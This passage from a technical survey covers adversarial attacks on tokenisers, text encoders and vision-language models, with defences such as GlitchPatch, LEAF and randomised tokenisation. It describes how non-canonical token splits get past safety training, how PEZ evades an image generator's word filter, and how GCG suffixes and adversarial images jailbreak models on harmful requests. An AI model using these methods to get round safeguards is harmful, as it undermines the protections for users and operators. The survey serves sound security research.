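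Part of that ratio comes from how the study defines the rate. A text has several times as many characters as words, so replacing a tenth of the characters takes many more edits than dropping a tenth of the words. Replacing one character changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, while dropping one word changed 1.0 to 1.7. The number of changed tokens is also an incomplete measure of harm. When both kinds of noise changed the same number of tokens, dropping words moved the model's representation of the sentence about three times as far as replacing characters did.

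A model that treats every character as a token should suffer less from typing errors, since each error changes only one token. Tao and colleagues tested this with CANINE, a character-level encoder, and three encoders that use pieces of words, and fine-tuned all four in the same way. With a tenth of the characters replaced, CANINE kept 70% of its original score on a test of sentence similarity, while the others kept 49% to 55%. With words dropped instead, all four kept 85% to 90%. CANINE also differs from the others in its design and pretraining, but those differences would probably have affected the results with dropped words too.

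Altıntaş and colleagues made a more controlled comparison. They trained 14 language models of about a billion parameters each, identical except for their tokenisers, and tested them on simple questions in five languages. Native speakers had altered the questions in ways that real users might, for example by misspelling words or typing on a foreign keyboard. The table shows the share of their accuracy that five of the models lost.

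| Tokeniser | English spelling and grammar errors | Other noise, English | Other noise, other languages | Average, all changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 8% | 10% | 18% | 17% |
| ByT5 | 4% | 14% | 18% | 22% |
| XGLM | 10% | 12% | 22% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 16% | 19% | 24% |
| Llama-3.2 | 11% | 15% | 24% | 26% |
| Mean of all 14 | 11% | 15% | 21% | 24% |

ByT5, which treats each byte as a token, performed best on English spelling and grammar errors but was close to average on other English noise, such as scanning errors and missing spaces. TokenMonster performed best overall, although its vocabulary has only 32,000 tokens and comes entirely from English text. It looks ahead before choosing each token, and it tends to give a word the same tokens regardless of capitals or spacing. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that this consistency explains the result.

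Both tokenisers have drawbacks. The model using TokenMonster was less accurate on unaltered questions. ByT5 needs far more tokens for the same text, so 100 billion training tokens covered about 100 gigabytes of text with ByT5 but 471 with Gemma-2's tokeniser.

Larger models still had the problem, at least up to 7 billion parameters. With the Llama-3.2 tokeniser, models of 300 million and 1 billion parameters both lost 26% of their accuracy, and one of 7 billion lost 22%. These losses come from random or everyday errors, so they are a poor guide to the worst case, in which an attacker looks for the most damaging edit.

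### Several token sequences for the same text

A tokeniser might split "tokenization" as "token|ization". If the vocabulary also contains "iza" and "tion", then "token|iza|tion" spells the same word. Only the sequence that the tokeniser itself produces is canonical. A word of $n$ letters has $n-1$ gaps between letters, and each gap may or may not be a boundary between tokens, so the number of possible sequences is at most

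$$2^{\,n-1}.$$

The 12 letters of "tokenization" can be split into consecutive pieces in 2,048 ways. The number of valid tokenisations is smaller because many of the pieces are not in the vocabulary, but it multiplies with each additional word.

*Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that models keep most of their performance on non-canonical token sequences, even though they train almost entirely on canonical ones. It tested three chat models on questions from 20 English benchmarks, with the text split at random into smaller tokens than usual. Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its normal performance, Llama-3.1-8B kept 87.7% and OLMo-2-7B kept 73.1%. Splitting the text into single characters reduced performance further, but Qwen still kept 90.8%.

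Some unusual splits even improved the model's performance. The Llama tokeniser groups the digits of a long number in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes "100|000|0". When Zheng and colleagues grouped them from the right, as people do, the model's accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%.

Before chat training, models did much worse. They often seemed to understand a question split into unusual tokens, but their answers were full of misspellings. Zheng and colleagues suggest that such a model treats the unusual tokens as spelling mistakes and continues in the same style. Chat training separates the user's message from the reply, so the model learns to write normally whatever the message looks like.

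Safety training seems to carry over to unusual token splits less well than comprehension does. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Geh and colleagues, which found that splitting the same request into different tokens could get past a model's safety training. This may be because early training includes plenty of untidy text, while the later stages use smaller, cleaner collections in canonical form.

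The two findings are compatible, because Zheng and colleagues drew their splits at random, whereas an attacker looks for the worst one. Steger and colleagues measured the difference on a harmless task, training a small Llama model to answer multiple-choice questions about the letters in words. Its accuracy was 94.0% with canonical tokens and 64.2% with random splits. It fell to 6.1% when they repeatedly tried nearby splits and kept the one that most favoured a wrong answer. Questions about spelling are an extreme case, since the split directly affects what the model can tell about the letters, but the result shows that average accuracy over random splits is a poor guide to accuracy on the worst split.

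English is also an easy case. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) tested random splits in 27 languages. On average, Llama-3.1-8B lost 23.8% of its performance, Qwen3-8B lost 11.4% and Gemma-3-12B lost 9.9%. In Zheng and colleagues' English tests, the same Llama model had lost only about 12%. Losses tended to be larger in languages that the tokeniser already cuts into many pieces. Most of the loss remained when Ghosh and Jyothi used only splits with almost the same number of tokens as the canonical one, so longer input wasn't the main cause.

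An attacker can use these sequences only by submitting tokens directly. Anyone who runs an open model locally can do this, as could a customer of a service that accepted token numbers instead of text. Typing into a chat website or planting text in an email that an assistant will process doesn't work, because the tokeniser always turns text into its canonical form. The safety problem therefore mainly concerns open models, whose users can also change the weights. Unusual splits can still arise by accident. Ghosh and Jyothi point out that developers sometimes trim or replace a model's vocabulary after training, which changes how the same text is split.

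### Glitch tokens

Text-Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, could explain what the game studio Nitrome was. When the user deleted the space before the name, writing "TheNitrome", the model talked about curry instead. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) traces the difference to the tokeniser, which split the name into "Nit" and "rome" when the space was there but produced the single token "TheNitrome" when it was not.

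Glitch tokens are usually strings that were common in the text used to build the tokeniser but rare or absent in the text used to train the model. One example, "TheNitrome", is part of the username "TheNitromeFan". *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) found evidence for this mismatch by comparing models. The largest GPT-2 had 67 confirmed under-trained tokens. GPT-J, which used GPT-2's tokeniser but trained on different text, had 200. GPT-NeoX, which used a tokeniser built from its own training data, had only 10.

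BPE also creates rare tokens by itself, as with "in" in the toy vocabulary. Sun, Yang and colleagues call these leftover tokens intermediate merge residues in *LiteToken* (2026). One example is "includ", which the Qwen tokeniser needed as a step towards "include" and "including" but now seldom produces. By their measure, residues make up 4% to 10% of the English part of six widely used vocabularies. A misspelling can make the tokeniser produce one, as when an extra "s" in "assembly" leaves the fragment "sembly".

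Land and Bartolo detect under-trained tokens from the model's weights. If a token never appears in training, no gradient changes its row in the embedding table. The row keeps its small starting values, or shrinks towards zero if training uses weight decay, so an unusually short embedding suggests an under-trained token. This test fails in models that use one table for both input and output tokens. In those models, training pushes every token that is never the right answer in roughly the same direction, so Land and Bartolo look for rows that point the same way as rows known to be unused.

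"Fishing for Magikarp" shortlists the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary and tests these tokens with prompts that would make a normal token very likely to be repeated. A token counts as under-trained if the model gives it a probability below 1%. For the open model OLMo, the paper also tests nearly the whole vocabulary and confirms 191 under-trained tokens, 175 of which were on the shortlist.

Estimates of how common glitch tokens are depend heavily on the test. Land and Bartolo typically confirmed 0.1% to 1% of a vocabulary as glitch tokens. Li and colleagues asked models to repeat a token, spell it and count its characters, and treated any failure as a glitch. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) applied the same three tasks to ten models, including recent ones such as Qwen3.8-27B, and found rates of 12% to 20%. A model can be well trained on a word and still miscount its letters,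 so many of these tokens are probably not under-trained. The problem has persisted, however, and Tang and colleagues cite users' reports of glitches in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.

### Finding glitch tokens with gradients

*GlitchMiner* uses gradients to decide which tokens to test next. It asks the model to repeat a token, writes the beginning of the reply for it, and measures how uncertain the model is about what comes next. The measure is entropy:

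$$H(t)=-\sum_{v\in\mathcal{V}}P(v\mid t)\log P(v\mid t),$$

where $t$ is the token under test, $\mathcal{V}$ is the vocabulary and $P(v\mid t)$ is the probability that the model continues with token $v$. If the model gives the right token a probability of 0.99 and another token 0.01, the entropy is about 0.06. If it spreads its probability evenly over four tokens, the entropy is about 1.39.

The search starts from one token and estimates the entropy of the 32 nearest untested tokens, using HotFlip's first-order estimate with entropy in place of the loss. It then runs the model on the eight tokens with the highest estimates and moves to the one with the highest true entropy. A token counts as a glitch only if the model fails to repeat it with three different prompts.

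Across ten models, the first 1,000 tokens that this search tested included 612 glitch tokens on average, 10.5% more than the best earlier method found. The gradient saves time but isn't essential, because a vocabulary has at most a few hundred thousand entries. Tang and colleagues tested every token in all ten of their models. Because the search looks for high entropy, it can also miss tokens that a model confidently mistakes for others.

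### Retokenisation drift

A gradient search can end on a sequence of tokens that the tokeniser would not produce from any text. Guo and colleagues noticed this with GBDA when the attack produced the tokens "jui|cy". Writing the word out and tokenising it again gave "juic|y", so the model received tokens that had not been tested in the search.

At GBDA's error rate of about 2%, and if each token changes independently, a sequence of 20 tokens stays intact with probability

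$$0.98^{20}\approx 0.67,$$

so about one in three would contain at least one change. GBDA succeeded in spite of these changes, but a GCG suffix, which small alterations often break, may be less tolerant.

A search can avoid drift by converting each candidate to text, tokenising it again and discarding it if the tokens differ. This check is fast because it doesn't run the model, but it also rejects some candidates that would have lowered the loss. GlitchMiner applies it to single tokens before starting its search, which removes vocabulary entries that no text can produce. A suffix must be checked as a whole, because the tokeniser splits "Jui" and "cy" differently when they stand together, even though each might pass alone.

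### What gradient attacks can and can't exploit

Drift is purely an obstacle for the attacker, and fragmentation is partly one. The first-order estimate compares one token with another in the same position, so it does not account for a letter change that splits one token into three and shifts every later token. Gradients also cannot pass through the tokeniser's merge rules. The workarounds used on image tokenisers rely on an encoder whose output changes smoothly with the pixels, which BPE lacks. An attacker who wants to misspell words for a model with subword tokens must therefore test each edit by running the model on it. HotFlip avoided this problem because its main target used single characters as tokens.

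A gradient search may well miss glitch tokens, even though they seem well suited to an attack. In the earlier example, candidates A, B and C had scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.85 for the product $e'\cdot g$ of their embeddings with the gradient. An untrained token with the embedding (0.01, 0.02) would score only 0.015. Where unused embeddings have shrunk towards zero, their tokens rank near the middle of the vocabulary and rarely make the shortlist, however strangely the model would react to them.

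A gradient search can use unusual token splits only when the attacker can submit tokens directly. A researcher who measures success on the optimised tokens, without converting them to text and tokenising that text again, may therefore report an attack that no ordinary user could carry out.

These attacks exploit the variety of the vocabulary. It holds tens or hundreds of thousands of words and fragments, and a search can join them in orders that no writer would use. The model's training data contains nothing like the resulting combinations, even when each token is well trained and the sequence is canonical.

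### Repairs and what they cost

Researchers have tested repairs for most of these weaknesses, mainly against typing errors, glitch tokens and unusual splits. Those tests don't show whether the repairs would stop a suffix chosen by GCG.

One defence is to split the training text into tokens at random, so that the model learns to treat different token sequences as the same text. Steger and colleagues trained a small Llama model on ten random splits of each example. With their best method, its accuracy under the search for the worst split rose from 6.1% to 69.6%. Its accuracy on canonically tokenised text was 94.0% before and between 93.8% and 96.2% afterwards, depending on how finely they had split the training text. The model runs as fast as before, but preparing and processing the extra copies lengthens training.

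The gains were much smaller in Ghosh and Jyothi's test, which used a larger model and general questions. They trained Qwen3-8B on English questions with 30 versions of each, then tested it in all the languages in their study. Accuracy rose from 78.3% to 81.8% on canonical text and from 71.8% to 74.8% on random splits. The relative loss from random splits hardly changed, at 8.5% before training and 8.6% after. Training on 30 identical canonical copies of each question instead raised the two accuracies to 81.2% and 73.7%, so most of the improvement came from the extra training rather than the variety.

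Training on misspelt text counters fragmentation in a similar way. Tao and colleagues added random character errors to half of the matching sentence pairs used to train a BERT encoder. With a tenth of the characters replaced, the encoder kept 59% of its score, compared with 52% without the added training errors, but it scored slightly lower on clean text.

Tang and colleagues tried to repair glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B by deleting the merge rule that creates each one, so that the tokeniser would leave it in pieces. This fixed 41% of the glitch tokens but broke 6.5% of the normal ones, and the overall glitch rate rose from 11.9% to 12.7%. For example, the rule for the glitch token "rastructure" was also a step towards the normal token "Infrastructure", which was split into three pieces once the rule was gone and failed their tests.

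Their own method, GlitchPatch, uses local retokenisation. After tokenisation, it replaces each known glitch token with ordinary tokens that spell the same string, without changing the tokeniser. To choose the replacement, it ranks the possible spellings by how reliably the model handles their tokens, then tests the top eight. The method depends on models' tolerance for unusual splits, which Zheng and colleagues had found.

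The method fixed 85.1% of glitch tokens across ten models. It made no normal token worse because it doesn't change them. Accuracy on practical tasks involving glitch tokens, such as copying text and completing names in code, rose from 45.2% to 67.8%. When a harmful request contained a glitch token, the rate of unsafe replies fell from 23.4% to 6.1%.

Building the replacement table took from about 20 minutes to two hours on eight graphics processors, and using it slowed the average request by less than 0.1%. Developers have to rebuild the table whenever they change the model or its vocabulary. The table also cannot replace glitch tokens that have no alternative spelling in normal tokens, which made up 5% of the glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B.

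LiteToken, the method of Sun and colleagues, removes merge residues from the vocabulary. It identifies them partly by the ratio

$$R=\frac{F_1}{F_1+F_2},$$

where $F_1$ is how often the token appears in the final tokenised text, and $F_2$ is how often the longer tokens built from it appear. For "in" in the toy vocabulary, $F_1$ is 0 and $F_2$ is 13, so the ratio is 0. A second test protects useful pieces such as "re", which have a low ratio but combine with many different neighbours.

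LiteToken runs the normal tokeniser first, so longer words still form. It then splits any residue that remains and lets the pieces join differently, such as turning "democr|atically" into "democratic|ally". The model needs no further training.

Sun and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on questions deliberately misspelt to produce residues. The misspellings lowered its score by 1.78 points with the original tokeniser and by 0.82 with LiteToken. About half of this difference came from a higher score on the misspelt questions, which rose from 79.66 to 80.16, and the rest came from a slightly lower score on the correctly spelt ones. In a separate test on clean questions, LiteToken lowered the score from 83.3 to 82.9. It also increased the number of tokens by about 1.5% in a sample of web sentences containing residues. The benefit is therefore small even on text chosen to show it, although removing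 unused tokens also saves some memory.

Text normalisation changes characters before tokenisation. NFKC, a standard form, replaces decorative characters, such as circled or bold mathematical letters, with plain ones. Of the 14 tokenisers that Altıntaş and colleagues compared, XGLM's applies NFKC. Its model lost 11% of its accuracy on questions written in such characters, compared with an average of 53% across all the models. However, normalisation prevents the model from writing the original characters or distinguishing them from plain ones. For instance, "x²" becomes "x2". NFKC also leaves look-alike letters from other alphabets unchanged, so a Cyrillic "а" in an English word can still break it into unfamiliar tokens.

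## 2023–2026: the text encoder in image generators and retrieval systems

Most image generators that take written prompts use a pretrained text encoder, and for several years the usual choice was CLIP's. These generators are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture in many small steps. Each step uses the encoder's vectors for the prompt through cross-attention. A CLIP-based retrieval system compares the encoder's output with stored image vectors. In both cases the text affects the result only through the encoder, so an attacker who can change the encoder's output needs no access to the rest of the system. Developers usually leave the encoder's weights unchanged, and CLIP's are public, so the attacker can compute exact gradients.

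Attacking the encoder alone also takes much less computation. Williams, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) point out in *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* that running GCG through a generator would require generating at least 512 images at every step.

Newer generators depend less on CLIP. According to *oboro* (2025), Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, two widely used open generators, rely on CLIP, while Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 combine it with T5, a text model from Google. *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) reports about 4.7 billion parameters for the largest T5 encoder and 354 million for a large CLIP text encoder. *i1* (2026), an open generator, uses a newer relative of T5. An attack on CLIP alone changes only part of what a generator with both encoders receives. The attacks described below targeted generators that use only CLIP.

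### PEZ: real tokens with a continuous memory

In *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023) introduced PEZ, the method that did poorly against chat models in the GCG comparison. They designed it to find a short prompt that describes a given picture, so that a user could generate similar pictures.

PEZ keeps a continuous vector for each position in the prompt, starting from the embeddings of random tokens. At each step it finds the real token nearest to each vector, runs the encoder on those tokens and computes the gradient there. It then applies that gradient to the continuous vectors:

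$$P'=\mathrm{Proj}_E(P),\qquad P\leftarrow P-\gamma\,\nabla_{P'}\big[1-\cos\big(T(P'),I(v)\big)\big].$$

Here $P$ holds the continuous vectors, $P'$ holds the nearest token embeddings, and $\gamma$ is the step size. $T$ and $I$ are CLIP's text and image encoders, and $v$ is the image.

In the earlier toy vocabulary, with embeddings (1, 0), (0, 2) and (3, 1), consider a search that starts at the first token, where the gradient is (−1, −0.5), with a step size of 0.6. The first step moves the continuous vector to (1.6, 0.3), which is still nearest to the first token, so the encoder receives the same input and the gradient stays the same. The second step moves the vector to (2.2, 0.6), which is nearest to the third token, so the prompt changes. A method that replaced the vector with the nearest embedding after every step would return to (1, 0) each time.

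This is the same straight-through estimator that is used on image tokenisers, but applied to words. Wen and colleagues borrowed the idea from methods for training neural networks whose weights can take only a few values.

Relaxation methods such as GBDA may lose accuracy when they convert mixtures of tokens to text. PEZ avoids this problem because it runs the encoder only on real tokens. It also needs much less compute per step than GCG, because it makes one forward and one backward pass and doesn't test candidate tokens. Without this testing, a new token isn't guaranteed to lower the loss. Williams and colleagues found that the quality of PEZ's prompts varied widely from step to step, so the attacker has to keep the best prompt found.

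Wen and colleagues ran PEZ for 3,000 steps on a CLIP model that shares its text encoder with Stable Diffusion 2, then gave the resulting prompts to Stable Diffusion 2. They used a larger CLIP model, not used in the search, to score how similar the generated images were to the originals. On MSCOCO photographs, eight-token prompts from PEZ scored 0.674. CLIP Interrogator, a tool that combines an automatic caption with phrases from a large bank, scored 0.690 with about 77 tokens but only 0.575 with eight.

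Eight vectors optimised without projection to real tokens scored only 0.420, even though the generator used the same text encoder. One likely reason is that the loss depends only on CLIP's single summary vector, while the generator uses the vectors at every position. Longer prompts had a milder form of the same problem. The loss kept falling as prompts grew, but beyond about 16 tokens the generated images became less similar to the original.

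PEZ can also get round word filters. Midjourney, a commercial image generator, had blocked a word to stop users from reproducing a copyrighted photograph. Wen and colleagues optimised a prompt that avoided the word and still reproduced the photograph. A longer list of blocked words did not stop the method, because the search could exclude those words too.

### A low loss and the wrong picture

Williams and colleagues compared PEZ with GCG and random search on 100 prompts written for Stable Diffusion. Given an image, each method searched for a prompt that would produce similar ones. GCG achieved slightly higher CLIP similarity than PEZ, but PEZ's prompts produced images closer to the originals. GCG and random search barely improved after 25 steps, and the images from their prompts were about equally good.

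That reverses the ranking on chat models. Williams and colleagues could not explain the reversal, or why the gradient helped GCG so little. One possible clue in the prompts is that GCG tended to settle on one or two tokens with strong associations and fill the remaining positions with unrelated ones, whereas PEZ found more tokens that matched the image.

BLIP-2, an ordinary captioning model that does no search, did about as well as PEZ. On a measure of the difference between two sets of images, where lower is better, BLIP-2 scored 0.049 and PEZ scored 0.048. BLIP-2's captions were also closer in meaning to the original prompts. CLIP similarity is therefore an unreliable guide to the images a generator will produce, and a study of attacks on the encoder also needs to check those images.

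### Five characters against Stable Diffusion

Zhuang, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion*, did check the images. Their attacker could add one five-character string to the prompt and had the weights of CLIP's text encoder, but never ran the generator during the search. An earlier attack had needed 10,000 runs of the generator for each prompt. The attacker looks for the altered prompt $x'$ whose embedding is least similar to that of the original, $x$:

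$$\min_{x'}\cos\big(T(x),T(x')\big).$$

To remove one object and leave the rest of the scene alone, the attacker first identifies the embedding entries linked to that object. Zhuang and colleagues had ChatGPT write ten simple scenes that ended with the object, then deleted the object from each. They kept only the entries that changed in the same direction in all ten scenes, and minimised the similarity over those entries.

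They compared three ways of choosing the characters on 20 prompts, with ten images for each. The scores below are CLIP similarities between the images and either the original prompt (middle column) or the name of the object to be removed (right-hand column). Lower scores mean a stronger attack.

| Added characters | Changing the whole image | Removing one object |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.277 | 0.229 |
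| Random | 0.271 | 0.223 |
| Greedy search | 0.255 | 0.204 |
| PGD | 0.226 | 0.189 |
| Genetic algorithm | 0.203 | 0.186 |

Random characters had almost no effect, so the damage depended on which characters were added. The genetic algorithm, which doesn't use gradients, did best. It tried 20 candidates in each of 50 rounds, or about 1,000 runs of the encoder, which is quick for such a small model. But the test was small, and average similarity scores don't show how often the picture's subject changed.

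Given an altered prompt for a black bicycle against a brick wall, the image generator produced robots instead. Zhuang and colleagues suspected that adding an "E" after "wall" had triggered an association with the film robot WALL-E. Adding only the "E" or the robot's name barely changed the similarity score, so the other added characters mattered too.

### Replacing one object with another

Shahgir, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Bias in Text-to-Image Generation with Adversarial Attacks*, set a harder goal. Their attacker adds a few tokens to a prompt such as "a horse swimming in a lake" so that Stable Diffusion 2.1 draws a swan. The search maximises

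$$\cos\big(H(x),H(t)\big)-\cos\big(H(x),H(s)\big),$$

where $x$ is the prompt with its suffix, $s$ the original sentence and $t$ the sentence with the new object. $H$ joins the encoder's vectors at all positions into one long vector, which is closer to what the generator uses than a single summary vector.

They wrote 100 pairs of this kind, ran ten attacks on each and generated five images per attack. An attack counted as successful if most of the images matched the new sentence. A vision-language model labeled the matches, and its labels agreed with human labels in 86% of a sample of 200.

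A version of GCG that changes one token at a time succeeded in 24.4% of attacks, and a version that changes several at once succeeded in 26.4%. Shahgir and colleagues attribute the difference to CLIP's low sensitivity to word order, which makes tokens easier to change independently. The settings may also have contributed. With five suffix tokens and a shortlist of five candidates for each, only 25 single-token swaps are possible, so most of the 512 trials in each step were duplicates.

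Success depended heavily on the direction of the swap. Turning a horse into a swan worked in 90% of attempts, as did replacing a fish in an aquarium with a turtle, but neither swap ever worked in reverse. Some pairs were more even, such as a man and a woman reading in a library, at 70% and 50%. Swapping a dragon and a knight beside a treasure chest failed in both directions.

Shahgir and colleagues expected more natural sentences to be easier targets, but a language model's perplexity scores had almost no correlation with success. Two other measures predicted success better. The first was how reliably the generator draws the new object when asked for it directly. For the second, they replaced the object in the sentence with a blank token and measured which of the two objects was closer to the result. This indicates what the model tends to supply by itself, which for the aquarium was a turtle.

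| Generator draws the new object reliably | New object is closer to the blank | Success, 100 handmade pairs | Success, 1,000 automatic pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 60.0% | 34.9% |
| Yes | No | 17.1% | 21.3% |
| No | Yes | 17.4% | 12.9% |
| No | No | 4.7% | 8.7% |

The pattern is weaker in the larger set, which a program built from MSCOCO captions and which includes pairs that look nearly alike.

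The suffixes often contained the name of the new object, and when Shahgir and colleagues banned the name, the search found synonyms or other token sequences that spelled it. A prompt that names both a fish and a turtle is arguably ambiguous, so drawing the turtle isn't clearly an error. The asymmetry may mostly reflect which of two named objects the generator is more likely to draw. Shahgir and colleagues used the attacks mainly to study such biases and left open whether other generators share them.

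### Training the text encoder against misspellings

Developers had already trained CLIP's image encoder to resist attacks, with methods such as TeCoA and FARE. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) did the same for the text encoder, using a method called LEAF.

Their attacker may insert, delete or replace up to $k$ characters, usually one or two. They chose characters over whole words because word swaps often change the meaning. Changing one letter can also do this, as when "bear" becomes "beer", and an image generator would then be correct to draw a beer. They therefore ruled out edits that create a new English word in training and in the retrieval and image tests.

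LEAF trains the encoder to give a misspelt sentence the embedding that the original encoder gave the correct one:

$$\min_\theta\sum_i\;\max_{S'_i}\;\big\lVert T_{\text{CLIP}}(S_i)-T_\theta(S'_i)\big\rVert_2^2 ,$$

where $S_i$ is a sentence, $S'_i$ a permitted misspelling and $\theta$ the weights of the new encoder. As with the robust image tokenisers, a developer can then put the new encoder straight into an existing system.

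The search for the worst misspelling uses no gradients with respect to the text, since one edited letter can change several tokens. It tries a space at each of 50 random positions, then tries 50 random characters at the position where the space did the most damage. This takes 3.2 seconds for a batch of 128 sentences, compared with 15 to 118 seconds for two versions of Charmer, an earlier attack. Encoders trained with the two attacks were about equally robust, at 59.8% and 60.2% accuracy on altered news stories.

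### Why a robust image encoder isn't enough

Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested all four combinations of ordinary and robust encoders on three sizes of CLIP. The table gives the results for the smallest. The model classifies a news story from AG News by comparing the story's text embedding with the embeddings of four pictures, one for each class. Charmer could change one character in each story, and the image attack could change each colour value by up to 2/255.

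| Robust encoders | Photographs, clean | Photographs, attacked | News, clean | News, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 76.4% | 0.0% | 74.4% | 44.7% |
| Image only | 74.7% | 47.6% | 78.7% | 44.5% |
| Text only | 73.4% | 0.0% | 73.9% | 60.1% |
| Both | 72.6% | 46.0% | 78.0% | 63.2% |

Making the image encoder robust did not improve accuracy on attacked text. CLIP encodes text and images separately, so changing the image encoder doesn't affect how far an altered sentence moves the text embedding. A generator such as Stable Diffusion doesn't use CLIP's image encoder to process the prompt, so making that encoder robust can't protect the generator from altered prompts.

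The robust text encoder also helped in retrieval and image generation. The retrieval rows below were measured with both encoders replaced and give the share of 1,000 MSCOCO queries for which the correct photograph ranked first. The other rows give the similarity between the original caption and the generated image, multiplied by 100.

| Test | Encoder | Clean | One character changed | Two characters changed |
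|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Original | 49.1% | 37.3% | 30.7% |
| Retrieval | Robust | 48.7% | 45.1% | 40.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Original | 31.5 | 27.5 | 23.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Robust | 31.0 | 28.0 | 25.2 |
| SDXL | Original | 31.9 | 28.3 | 24.7 |
| SDXL | Robust | 31.8 | 29.4 | 27.1 |

With two characters changed, the robust encoder recovered about half of the lost retrieval accuracy, but only about a quarter to a third of the similarity lost in generation. With one character changed in a second set of captions, Stable Diffusion 1.5 did slightly worse with the robust encoder than with the original.

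### Costs on clean inputs and remaining gaps

In the smallest model, replacing only the text encoder with the robust one lowered accuracy on clean photographs by three percentage points and on clean news by half a point. The two larger models lost at most 1.5 points on photographs and nothing on news. Replacing both encoders lowered clean retrieval by about two points in one of the larger models and nearly five in the other. Across 13 other image datasets, replacing both encoders in the smallest model cut average clean accuracy from 71.6% to 66.3%. Accuracy on satellite pictures fell from 63.4% to 28.7%, though the test doesn't show how much of this came from the text encoder.

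Without the ban on new words, accuracy on clean photographs fell to 65.5% instead of 72.6%. An encoder trained to treat "bear" and "beer" as the same word loses useful distinctions, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that the embeddings of different class names had moved closer together.

They also used PEZ to reconstruct captions from their embeddings. It recovered 46.4% of the words from the robust encoder's embeddings and 34.4% from the original's. They count the higher recovery rate as a gain in interpretability, but it would also help anyone trying to read private text from stored embeddings.

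LEAF's training covers only misspellings. Abad Rocamora and colleagues did not test word substitutions or attacks that optimise text and image together. Word substitutions caused most of the transfer to CLIP in the joint attacks on retrieval. In *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, Tran and Rossetto (2025) later tested one of the robust encoders on 190 video-search queries and about a million video frames. It was among the most stable of the seven models when they changed spelling, capitals or punctuation. Synonyms and rewording that kept the meaning still changed its rankings considerably.

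Work on hardening CLIP in 2026 has continued to focus on images. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) trains the image encoder against altered images, and *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) uses richer text descriptions to make better altered images for training. *TEA* (2026) retrains the text encoder to stop a generator from drawing a chosen concept, leaving the generator's own weights unchanged. It trains a second network to distinguish prompts that contain the concept from safe ones by their encoder vectors, while training the encoder to make the two kinds indistinguishable. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, which also uses T5, adversarial prompts succeeded less often against *TEA* than against any other method in the comparison.

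## 2024–2026: what text and image attacks each add on generative vision-language models

An image alone can make a generative vision-language model write what an attacker wants, at least when the attacker has the model's gradients. Adding a text attack is worthwhile only if it brings a further benefit, such as success on requests where the image fails, smaller changes to each input, or better transfer to models whose weights the attacker doesn't have. Recent studies provide more evidence for some of these benefits than for others.

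### Text and images on the same requests

*FORCE* (Lin, Paren and colleagues, 2025) compared GCG suffixes with adversarial images on five open vision-language models, using 100 harmful requests. The image attack was ordinary PGD with changes of up to 32/255. The table gives success rates, with each model's language component in brackets where the model's name identifies it.

| Target | GCG suffix | PGD, up to 100 images | PGD, one image |
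|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6 (Mistral) | 74% | 61% | 26% |
| InstructBLIP (Vicuna) | 53% | 84% | 53% |
| Idefics3 (Llama 3) | 34% | 53% | 36% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 13% | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5% | 5% | 1% |

Which attack works better depends on the model. Of the five models, LLaVA-v1.6 appears most vulnerable when tested only with suffixes, and InstructBLIP when tested only with images.

The comparison is limited, however, because all five models were transfer targets and the text and image attacks came from different source models. Lin and colleagues optimised the suffixes on Mistral-7B, a language model that takes no images, and the images on LLaVA-v1.5, which contains Vicuna. Each attack succeeded most often on the target whose language component came from the same family as its source. The results may therefore reflect the choice of source models as much as any difference between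 text and images, although Schaeffer and colleagues found that a shared language model did not by itself help images to transfer.

The other weakness is that the image attacker could try up to 100 images on each request, while the paper doesn't state how many suffixes GCG could try. With only one image, PGD drops to 53% on InstructBLIP, the same as GCG, and to 36% on Idefics3, two points above GCG. If GCG had only one suffix per request, the images' advantage on these two models came almost entirely from the extra attempts.

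Even a fairer comparison of this kind couldn't show how many requests text attacks succeed on where image attacks fail, because it reports only totals. On LLaVA-v1.6, the suffixes worked on 74 requests and the images on 61. Using both would still succeed on only 74 if the images worked only where the suffixes did, but on 100 if the images worked on all 26 requests where the suffixes failed. For Llama-3.2-Vision the range is only 13 to 14, so images add at most one request. For the other models, measuring what each attack adds requires results for individual requests.

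### Optimising the suffix and the image together

An attacker can also send a suffix and an image in the same message. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Align is not Enough*, searched for one pair that would work on many requests, by minimising

$$-\sum_i \log p\big(y_i \mid v',\; q_i\,\Vert\, s\big)$$

over the image $v'$ and the suffix $s$. Here $q_i$ is a request and $y_i$ the reply that the attacker wants. The search alternates between the two inputs. It keeps the suffix fixed for 50 PGD steps on the pixels, then keeps the image fixed for 20 GCG steps on the suffix, and repeats this for 50 rounds. Each half therefore adapts to the latest version of the other, whereas Co-Attack settles the text before it changes the image. To reduce overfitting to the source model, the search also uses gradients computed at several points near the current image and suffix.

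Wang and colleagues searched for attacks using 25 requests and tested them on 100 others. GPT-4 judged whether each reply did what the request asked. These success rates are for attacks on the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA.

| Target | GCG alone | Image alone | Optimised together |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B (source) | 75% | 46% | 80% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 50% | 45% | 55% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 59% | 58% | 64% |
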